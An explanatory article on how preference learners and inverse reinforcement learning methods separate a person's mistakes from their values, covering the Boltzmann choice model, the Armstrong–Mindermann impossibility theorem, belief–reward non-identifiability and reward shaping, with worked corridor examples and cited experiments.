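# User error or model error: how preference learners explain behaviour they did not predict

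## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and what a surprise can mean

A preference learner is a system that works out what a person wants from what the person does. A simple example is a music service that picks the next song based on which ones the listener skipped. A more ambitious one is a household robot that watches its owner lay the table and then lays it the same way. Engineers build these systems because what people want is hard to write down. Nobody has a good formula for a clean kitchen, for example, but most people can clean one while a machine records what they do.

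When a person does something the learner did not predict, the person may have misremembered, misjudged or pressed the wrong button. Or the learner may have an outdated model of the world or a wrong model of the person. The recorded action can be identical in both cases. A learner that misattributes the mistake will "correct" people who were right, or treat their errors as preferences.

### From actions to wants

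Researchers mostly study the problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In IRL, a situation (or "state") is how things stand at one moment, such as where the person is and which doors are open. An action is something the person can do there. A world model, or dynamics, describes which situations exist and what each action leads to, with probabilities where the outcome is uncertain. A reward function assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the person uses to pick an action in each situation.

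Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a world model and a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a world model and a record of somebody's actions and infers a reward function. Its largest published application is probably in Google Maps, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes in its survey of the field. A team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

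Ng and Russell saw that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the person acts perfectly. Another weakness, which gets less attention, is that IRL usually takes the world model as given. In an AI Alignment Forum essay about IRL with false assumptions, Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable for an expert parking a car, where a simulator can supply the dynamics, but they think it fails for most records of human life. They also point out that actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and that nobody observes either directly.

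### The noisy-choice formula

People do not always take the best action open to them. A learner that assumed they did would be stuck at the first odd move, because its model would have given that move a probability of zero. So most learners assume that people choose noisily, with better actions more likely than worse ones. The standard version, the Boltzmann or softmax formula, is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

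where the sum runs over every action a′ available in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of action a: its immediate reward plus what the person can expect to gain afterwards. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and a larger β means less noise.

Suppose somebody values tea at 2 and coffee at 1. With β = 1, the probability of choosing tea is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. With β = 3, it is about 95 percent. With β = 0, the values have no effect and the probability is 50 percent. The probability depends only on β and the difference between the values, so somebody with the same β who valued tea at 12 and coffee at 11 would be just as likely to choose tea.

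Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. The same formula is used to train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. Its central assumption, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, is that how much more likely someone is to choose one option than another should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis notes that the assumption breaks down when options resemble each other. Suppose somebody likes tea and coffee equally and picks each half the time. If a second, identical cup of coffee is added, the formula predicts that they will pick each cup a third of the time, and therefore coffee two times in three, although few people would actually choose coffee more often because of the extra cup.

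There is less agreement about what the noise represents than about the formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the formula as a form of noisy optimality, in which the person aims at the best action and sometimes misses. Rawat and Rust give a derivation from economics in which the person always takes the action worth most to them. That worth is Q plus a private amount that the observer cannot see. If the private amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the observer's probabilities match the formula exactly, with β equal to one divided by the spread of the private amounts. A low β can therefore describe either a careless person or a careful one who knows a lot that the observer does not.

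### A detour

A robot works alongside a person in a building. Two corridors, one short and one long, lead to the person's destination. The short corridor is clear on the robot's map, so the robot predicts that the person will take it. The person takes the long one. At least four explanations are consistent with this choice.

| Why the person took the long corridor | What was wrong | What would help |
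|---|---|---|
| The person falsely believes that the short corridor is blocked | The person's world model | Telling the person that it is clear |
| The person meant to take the short corridor and turned the wrong way | The person's execution | Getting the person to the short corridor anyway |
| The person likes the long corridor | The learner's model of the person | Learning the preference and going along |
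| The short corridor is blocked | The learner's world model | Updating the map |

The false belief and the wrong turn are user errors. In the other two stories, the person made no mistake, and the error is the learner's.

It is useful to distinguish false beliefs from slips, because a person with a false belief will take the long corridor again tomorrow, while a person who slipped probably won't. Both happen in practice. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) had people think aloud while they worked out the rules of games that were new to them. Across 144 playthroughs, the researchers counted 15 times when a player settled on a wrong explanation of how something worked, and players later corrected 11 of these. One player was sure that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough. The 15 is likely an undercount, since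 people do not voice every thought. Players also planned badly and carried out plans badly when they had the rules right.

Ordinary observers explain behaviour in the same range of ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people a small map on which somebody took the long way round to a vegetarian café. The map also had a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Forty people, told nothing about what the walker knew or liked, wrote down explanations for the route. Some thought the walker had been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Others attributed the route to preference, or to avoiding the temptation of the donuts. False belief and preference ranked above temptation. A separate group of 120, told that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had gone to the café before, favoured avoiding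 temptation instead.

Evans and colleagues built a computer model to match these judgements. It searches over possible walkers, each with beliefs, likes and dislikes, a degree of impatience and a level of noise. The search leaves out the possibility that the direct route to the café is blocked and the map is wrong. That was reasonable in the experiment because the experimenters drew the map, but a robot in a real building may have a map that is wrong.

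### Two ways for the learner to be wrong

A learner's world model can be wrong because something changed after the last update, or because its sensors could never detect the relevant fact. A person who acts on a fact the learner does not observe has private information. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example closest to the corridor story. A drone shares a room with a person and predicts that the person will walk straight to a known goal, but the person swerves around spilt coffee. The researchers note that a swerve like this can be caused by an obstacle missing from the robot's map or by a destination that is not in its model. Their remedy is to lower the drone's confidence in its predictions, which keeps it out of the person's way without identifying why the person swerved.

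A preference learner can mistake the effect of a person's private information for a preference. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), people steered a robotic blimp towards one of three goals by pushing it and talking to it. They knew where an obstacle was, but the software had no information about it. In one run, the person wanted the blimp to reach Goal 2 but pushed it towards Goal 1 to avoid the obstacle in between. The software ranked Goal 1 as most likely, and settled on Goal 2 only after the person added "go right". The blimp then curved round the obstacle.

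Even with a perfect map, the learner's model of the person can be wrong, for example because it leaves out something the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes down on a robot arm because cups should stay close to the table. The robot could learn this preference from the push if it could represent people as caring about distance to the table, but it can't. Its model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. Bobu and colleagues point out that existing methods try to identify which of the robot's hypotheses is correct but never check whether any of them is. Similarly, a learner can easily discover that someone likes long corridors if "prefers the long way" is among its options, but if it can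 only represent people as wanting to arrive quickly, it will have trouble explaining the person's route.

The learner can also have the right list of values but the wrong behavioural model, the assumption about how values turn into actions. In another donut experiment, the walker ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that did not include temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise. The model that included temptation gave a 59 percent probability to a preference for the café. People also favoured the café, by 54 to 46, but the margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence of what people infer. The experiment does show how much the inferred preference can depend on the behavioural model.

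The four explanations are also less clearly separated than a table makes them look. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. That person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

### What to do about it

Each explanation calls for a different response, and researchers have built systems for most of them, usually one at a time. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) corrects the person. In a simulated test, somebody comes home to find most of the household's objects moved. The robot follows the person, estimates what they have seen, and points out objects that they need and would look for in the wrong place. "Wrong" means different from the robot's own map, and Kolb and colleagues warn that a robot with a poor map may misinform people.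 The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) does not address a person's false belief until the belief gets in the way. When a man cannot find the apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

Another option is to help the person past the mistake without discussing it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their software estimates where the player expected a key press to send the craft, then picks the action that actually sends it there. This needs an accurate model of how the craft moves, which Reddy and colleagues assume the software has.

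The guide robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) attributes unexpected behaviour to the pedestrian's preferences. If a pedestrian turns towards an unexpected café, the robot infers that the destination has changed and adjusts its help. The paper assumes that the robot and the pedestrian both see the whole situation, and the robot has a complete list of possible goals, so it never considers a closed street as an explanation.

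When a person does something unexpected, a system can update its map of the world, treating the person as a source of facts. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that infers hidden pedestrians from the behaviour of the driver ahead. In a simulator, with five drivers and 1,440 approaches to a crossing, the average error of the car's map fell from 1.085 to 0.169 on the paper's measure. Results on street video were more mixed. The probability assigned to the pedestrian's true position rose from 0.064 to 0.257 when the car ahead had stopped, but dropped to 0.002, far worse than a blind guess, when that car was moving fast. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lets the user correct the robot in words. If a wheelchair-mounted arm will not open a drawer because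 its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can object that the drawer is closed. In the simplest case the software then overwrites the model, which is the right repair when the user is right.

In the corridor example, the wrong response can be worse than none. If the robot says "the short way is clear" to someone who has just seen the ladder lying across it, it will annoy them, and could endanger them if they believe it. If it marks the corridor as blocked because one person took a wrong turn, it will send everyone else the long way round. If the corridor was blocked but the robot infers that the person likes long walks, it will keep leading them the long way after the ladder has gone, and may treat each time they go along with it as further evidence of that preference.

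## Why behaviour cannot separate a person's rationality from their values

A learner cannot find out whether the detour was a mistake just by watching the person in the corridor, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a one-line proof of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most of their paper deals with the obvious reply, that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation, and their argument against that reply is partly proof and partly conjecture.

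### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, such as skill, haste, forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. If the same person came to want different things, only R would change.

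A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with values R who decides by p would behave exactly as the observed person does in every situation. A machine built to help people needs R separately from p, because with only π it could copy the person but would copy their mistakes too.

The observer in this set-up has better data than any real learner. It knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up yet, and it knows exactly how the world works. It can already predict every action, so further watching would add nothing. Even so, the following holds:

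For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The pair formed by this planner and any reward function R is compatible with π, so the behaviour rules out no reward function.

Planners that respond to a person's values cause the same problem as planners that ignore them. This matters because using a planner that ignores values looks like cheating, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial.

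### Five explanations of two choices

Suppose a person faces two situations each day. At a fork, they can take the short corridor or the long one, and at the kettle, they can make tea or coffee. Neither choice affects what happens later, so only the immediate rewards matter. The person always takes the long corridor and always makes tea. They like tea and want to arrive quickly, but they wrongly believe that the short corridor is blocked.

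Each row of this table is a planner-reward pair compatible with what the person does. The last column gives the actions a machine would choose if it maximised the reward function in that row.

| Planner | Short, long | Tea, coffee | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: takes the best option that the person believes is open | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Short, tea |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
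| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Long, tea |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Short, coffee |
| Sensible, reversed: takes the worst option that the person believes is open | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Long, coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair describes a person who acts out of habit and wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so even their mistakes count as what they wanted. The anti-greedy pair puts a minus sign on that reward function and uses a planner that always picks the worst action, so it describes someone who always does what they hate.

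The last row applies the same reversal to the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that flips the sign of its input and then does what p would do. So −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. Under this explanation, the person hates tea and speed and is systematically bad at avoiding them.

All five rows predict the same behaviour, but between them they recommend every possible combination of corridor and drink.

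More data of the same kind would not help. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it also preserves the person's order of preference, so it does no harm. If several reward functions fit an optimal person's behaviour in one environment, watching that person in other environments can narrow them down. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine rewards up to a constant. That works when the learner already knows how the person turns values into actions. Otherwise, each new environment only extends the policy, and the one-line proof still applies to the extended policy.

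### What the ignorance costs

A machine that cannot tell which reward function is right cannot count on finding a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. A policy's regret under a reward function is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the chosen policy earned. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

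Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this bound for a machine whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to people by treating their behaviour as a corrupted version of their best policy. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. For a reward function R, let B and W be the highest and lowest totals any policy can earn. If the chosen policy earns V under R, its regret is B − V. Under −R all the totals change sign, so the best available is −W, the chosen policy earns −V, and its regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W whatever the policy is, so at least one of them is at least half of B − W. Choosing the R with the widest gap between B and W gives the bound, which is half that gap.

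In the corridor example, let the better option in each situation be worth 1 and the worse one −1. A machine that picks the right corridor and the right drink earns 2, and one that gets both wrong earns −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A machine that commits to any fixed pair of choices risks a regret of 4. One that tosses a coin each time earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 2, the lowest that any machine can guarantee. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, in which the machine does not know which state is valuable. No policy beats alternating between them, which loses half the attainable value.

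This is a worst-case bound over all reward functions, including absurd ones. In practice, it shows only that a machine can't use caution to make up for knowing nothing about the planner.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that a learner cannot separate a person's rationality from their values by preferring simple theories. People often suggest this approach when they meet the theorem, because data never single out one theory in any field and scientists deal with that by preferring simple ones.

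They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than that program. The indifferent pair consists of the policy and an instruction to return it whatever the rewards are. The greedy pair consists of the policy, a rule that assigns 1 to the action it picks and 0 to the rest, and a line that picks the action with the largest number. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a constant c of the shortest compatible pair.

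The reversed pair is just as simple. Putting a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward function turns any program that produces the sensible pair into one that produces the reversed pair, which describes a person with the opposite values.

These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 means the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to c-reasonable languages, in which reversing any pair, or converting it into a degenerate pair, never adds more than c to the length. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and they leave it to intuition how small c should be. A small c seems a mild assumption for ordinary languages, because the conversions take a few lines of code.

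The size of c matters. One referee, in the reviews that NeurIPS published (2018), complained that the number of pairs within c of the shortest grows exponentially with c, so being one of them may not mean much. The same arithmetic applies to a learner that weights explanations by simplicity in the usual way, halving the weight for every extra bit. If a degenerate pair were twenty bits longer than the sensible one, it would have about a millionth of the weight, and the learner would pick the sensible pair on simplicity alone. The theorems limit how much longer the degenerate pairs can be, but they don't show that these pairs are shorter than the sensible one.

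So the argument depends heavily on the claim that the sensible pair has a much longer description than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and give three reasons for it.

Human biases are complicated in detail. In an experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get such quantities right for every situation. What counts as a bias rather than a preference also depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. People have also looked for a simple account of human rationality for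 thousands of years without finding one.

The first and third of these show that the sensible pair is complicated. But the policy is complicated too, since a human brain produces it, and the conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest program for the policy. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked through wants and plans, the sensible pair could be as short as any other. The argument from disagreement is stronger. If two observers know exactly the same behaviour and divide it differently into bias and preference, the division seems to contain something that the behaviour does not. For example, paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number and paying more for chocolate that tastes better are both just facts about what someone pays. This argument is plausible, though not a proof. The referee found this part of the case thin at first but was persuaded by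 the reply.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. It does not rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs either if the planner can read the reward function's program, though the proof is only a sketch. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because one half of each degenerate pair is very simple. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

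In physics, someone could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and nobody gives up on simple theories for that reason. But predicting the result of every possible experiment would achieve most of what physics is for, while a machine that can predict everything a person will do still has to choose which row of the table to act on.

### Normative assumptions

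Something other than behaviour has to break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption: an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that observation of behaviour cannot supply. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. It also shows up in the probabilities. To work out how well a reward function R explains a policy π, a learner has to average over planners:

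P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over every planner p. The term P(p) says how likely each way of deciding is before any behaviour comes in. Without it, the left-hand side has no value.

Every working preference learner contains a normative assumption. The noisy-choice formula, for example, assumes that people mostly do what is best for them and that their errors have no pattern. Weaker assumptions are possible, such as "people are at least somewhat rational" or "anchoring is a bias". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of a rational agent, so designers cannot simply take the assumption from an agreed theory.

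People infer one another's motives all the time, as the strangers in the café experiment did, and this is a natural objection to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this. They conclude that, because the theorem applies to human observers too, people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. That seems right, and it means that an observer with the right starting assumptions can solve the problem in practice, at least roughly. It doesn't show how to give a machine those assumptions, or that the assumptions people share are correct.

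Asking people what they want does not by itself solve this problem. Speech is also behaviour, and so part of the policy, and a learner needs assumptions about when it is sincere. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speeches nobody should take literally. Without the right assumptions, a learner could interpret everything anyone has ever written in the same way, as moves in a game by perfectly rational players.

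Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a handful of labelled examples teaches a machine roughly what a preference is, so it can then learn about preferences from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste and much less like hindsight bias or racial bias. A machine could then learn categories that fit the examples but go wrong everywhere else, and it would treat psychology papers only as more human behaviour to predict. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves would be ill-defined. Armstrong does not say which scenario is more likely.

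Looking inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his behaviour that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, a reader would have to trust that a variable called "card estimate" really is one, and neurons have no such labels.

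### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) investigates how little a learner needs to assume. It describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that is wrong about the student's bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

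Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. The network receives a world model and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network, the reward function, or both until the network's policies match the demonstrator's. The theorem applies when both are adjusted without further assumptions, so they added assumptions.

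They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes planners that behave arbitrarily across tasks, but it doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because someone could act against their own values in the same way on every task. They therefore tried adding a second assumption, in two versions. In one, the learner knows the true reward function for some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and applies it to the rest. In the other, the learner knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect agents, and training then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

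Shah and colleagues ran their tests in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without noise, for twelve in all. One kind was optimal. Two overvalued nearby rewards, and one of these foresaw its own weakness and planned around it. The other three were respectively short-sighted, overconfident about where a move would lead, and underconfident. The learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them came with the true reward function. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred reward function by the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collected when following it. They also checked how often the fitted planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's next move when the walls had changed.

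| Method | Score, average of all twelve | Score, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network assumes noisy choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
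| Exact planner, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The version without the near-optimal start illustrates the theorem, because it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better than any other version but inferred values that were almost worthless. It scored 2.6 percent with all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network accounted for all of the behaviour and the inferred rewards for none of it. The exact planner predicted moves badly but recovered an optimal demonstrator's values almost perfectly. Many moves in these mazes are equally good, which makes prediction hard, but the comparison is still a reason not to judge a preference learner by how well it predicts.

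Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own results. They point out that, with an optimal demonstrator, the gain from learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. But averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than both versions that learned the planner, and with two of the noisy demonstrators it fell below 9 percent. Better networks would presumably shrink the loss, but the assumptions are harder to remove. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and the experiment had no human participants.

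### Later results

Later work has shown what a learner can recover under particular assumptions, without overturning the theorem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. Suppose the learner assumes only that the person improves, so that the average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. Then it can do nearly as well as the person by treating the latest choice as the best one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the alternatives. The learner can recover those values under stronger assumptions, namely that the person's choices follow the noisy-choice formula with a known β and that the person's own estimates settle on the truth. It then works the values out from how often the person chooses each option,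 but gets them wrong if it has the wrong β.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, allow the observer to interfere. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A user with confirmation bias tends to see a favourite option's failures as successes. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user then gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, it took 16 to 27 rounds to tell the two apart reliably. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they think fabricating outcomes should be forbidden. The method is also guaranteed to work only if the user is one of the two types in the model.

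Biechy and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for users whose bias does not depend on what they believe. Suppose a person fails to notice half of all good meals. To this person, a café that serves a good meal 80 percent of the time seems to serve one 40 percent of the time. The person will choose among cafés exactly as an unbiased person would in a town where every café served good meals half as often. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people made them. In their simulations, the best classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

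Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would not have this problem, because it would know how good the cafés were. They assume it knows the environment perfectly so they can isolate the question of rationality. Their theorem therefore understates the difficulty for a learner whose own world model may be wrong. This learner has to infer the world, the planner and the reward function together. The person's beliefs about the world are also unknown, and behaviour only partly reveals them, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

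In the corridor example, the sensible explanation includes a false belief only because the set-up guarantees that the short corridor is open. Without that guarantee, the table would need a sixth row, in which the person is fully rational, likes tea, wants to arrive quickly, and correctly believes that the short corridor is blocked. No normative assumption about people can rule out that row, because whether the corridor is blocked is a fact about the building.

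## Why behaviour cannot separate a person's beliefs from their values

A learner that already knows a person's planner (how they turn values and beliefs into actions) still cannot work out the person's values from their choices, because those choices also depend on the person's beliefs about the world, which the learner cannot see either.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They model people who think ahead as they choose repeatedly among a few options, such as whether to take a job this year. A person's policy can be computed from their reward function, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and their discount factor, which is how much less a reward counts for each step they have to wait. Rawat and Rust explain that nobody can reverse this calculation without extra assumptions. Many combinations produce the same policy,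 so rewards and beliefs are non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data on a person's choices can determine them.

### One choice, three explanations

Every morning, a person on the way to a meeting chooses between the two corridors. The long corridor always gets them there slightly late, which is worth 3 to them. If the short corridor is clear, it gets them there on time, which is worth r. If it is blocked, they miss the meeting, which is worth 0. The person believes that the short corridor is clear with probability p. A robot at the fork records which corridor they take but does not see whether or when they reach the meeting.

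The short corridor is a gamble with an expected value of p × r. The log-odds of the gamble are the natural logarithm of the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. Under the noisy-choice formula, they equal

β(p × r − 3)

The person takes the short corridor on 88 percent of mornings, which means log-odds of 2. At least three explanations fit.

| β | p | r | Log-odds |
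|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 × (5 − 3) = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 × (5 − 3) = 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 |

In the top row, the person thinks the corridor is clear half the time and cares a lot about being on time. In the middle row, they are sure it is clear and care half as much. In the bottom row, they choose more reliably and care slightly less than in the top row. With another thousand mornings of data, the robot could estimate the 88 percent figure more precisely, but all three rows would still fit.

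Suppose the robot's map gives the short corridor only a 0.1 chance of being clear. If the person believes 0.5, then the person, the map or both must be wrong. The robot cannot tell which from the choices, because the formula contains the person's belief and not the actual chance. Somebody who wrongly believes 0.5 when the true chance is 0.1 behaves exactly like somebody who rightly believes 0.5 while the robot's map is out of date. The robot could get further if it knew how the person formed the belief, for instance by walking past the corridor a minute earlier, but it cannot learn this from the choices.

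### Counting the unknowns

The gap between data and unknowns grows when actions have later consequences. Suppose a problem has three situations and two actions in each. The person's policy provides three independent numbers, because the probability of one action in a situation fixes the probability of the other. The reward function has six unknowns, one for each action in each situation. The person's beliefs have twelve, because the person assigns probabilities to three possible next situations for each of the six combinations of situation and action, and two of those probabilities fix the third. The learner therefore has three numbers from which to infer 18 unknowns, even if it knows β and the discount factor.

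The three data are also less informative than they look. Rearranging the noisy-choice formula gives

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

so, as with the tea and coffee, only differences in value within a situation show up in the choices. Each Q mixes the present with the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next situation s′, γ is the discount factor, p(s′ | s, a) is the person's belief about where the action leads, and V(s′) is what they expect to gain from s′ onwards. A person may choose a corridor because they enjoy walking along it or because of where they think it goes, and both reasons contribute to the same Q.

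### Rewards that fit perfectly and predict badly

Any behaviour that follows the noisy-choice formula can be fitted with β set to 1 if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In the corridor example, the short corridor gets −0.13 and the long one −2.13, which gives the required difference of 2.

This works for longer problems too. In the econometric version of the model, the value of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. If the future is worth nothing, exp(Q) is the choice probability. These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every situation is worth nothing, as assumed, and the formula returns the person's choice probabilities.

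Every situation is worth the same under this reward function, so it doesn't matter where an action leads, and the function fits the person's behaviour whatever they believe. For the same reason, it is useless for prediction. If builders rerouted the short corridor to the car park, a learner using this reward function would predict that the person would keep taking it on 88 percent of mornings. Rawat and Rust use the example to warn that a perfect fit does not show that the rewards are right.

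The logarithm is one case of reward shaping, which replaces the true reward function r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h assigns any number at all to each situation. It works like a deposit: the person gains h when they enter a situation and pays it back when they leave. Whatever route they take, the gains and payments in between cancel, so their behaviour stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, when the learner knows β, the discount factor and where actions lead, these are the only reward functions that fit. In the problem with three situations, a learner that already knew all twelve beliefs would therefore still have three free numbers to choose, one value of h per situation.

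Shaping stops being harmless when the environment changes. Suppose, in a simpler version of the example, that neither corridor is ever blocked. The person values taking the short corridor at 0 and the long one at −2. The long corridor leads into an atrium whose only exit leads to the meeting. With β = 1 and no discounting, the person takes the short corridor 88 percent of the time. Now let h be 5 for the atrium and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward function gives 3 for taking the long corridor and −5 for leaving the atrium, which still adds up to −2. It describes somebody who loves arriving in the atrium and hates leaving it, but it predicts the short corridor with the same 88 percent probability.

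Then builders reroute the long corridor around the atrium. The real person, who never cared about the atrium, chooses between the corridors as before. Under the shaped reward function, the long corridor is now worth 3 and the person no longer has an atrium to leave, so the learner predicts that the person will take the short corridor only 5 percent of the time.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar result in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. One method had learned rewards that were mixed with information about how the robot's body moved, and the robot failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. A method designed to separate the shaping term from the reward let the robot learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that rewards do not depend on the action taken, but few human decisions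 meet these conditions.

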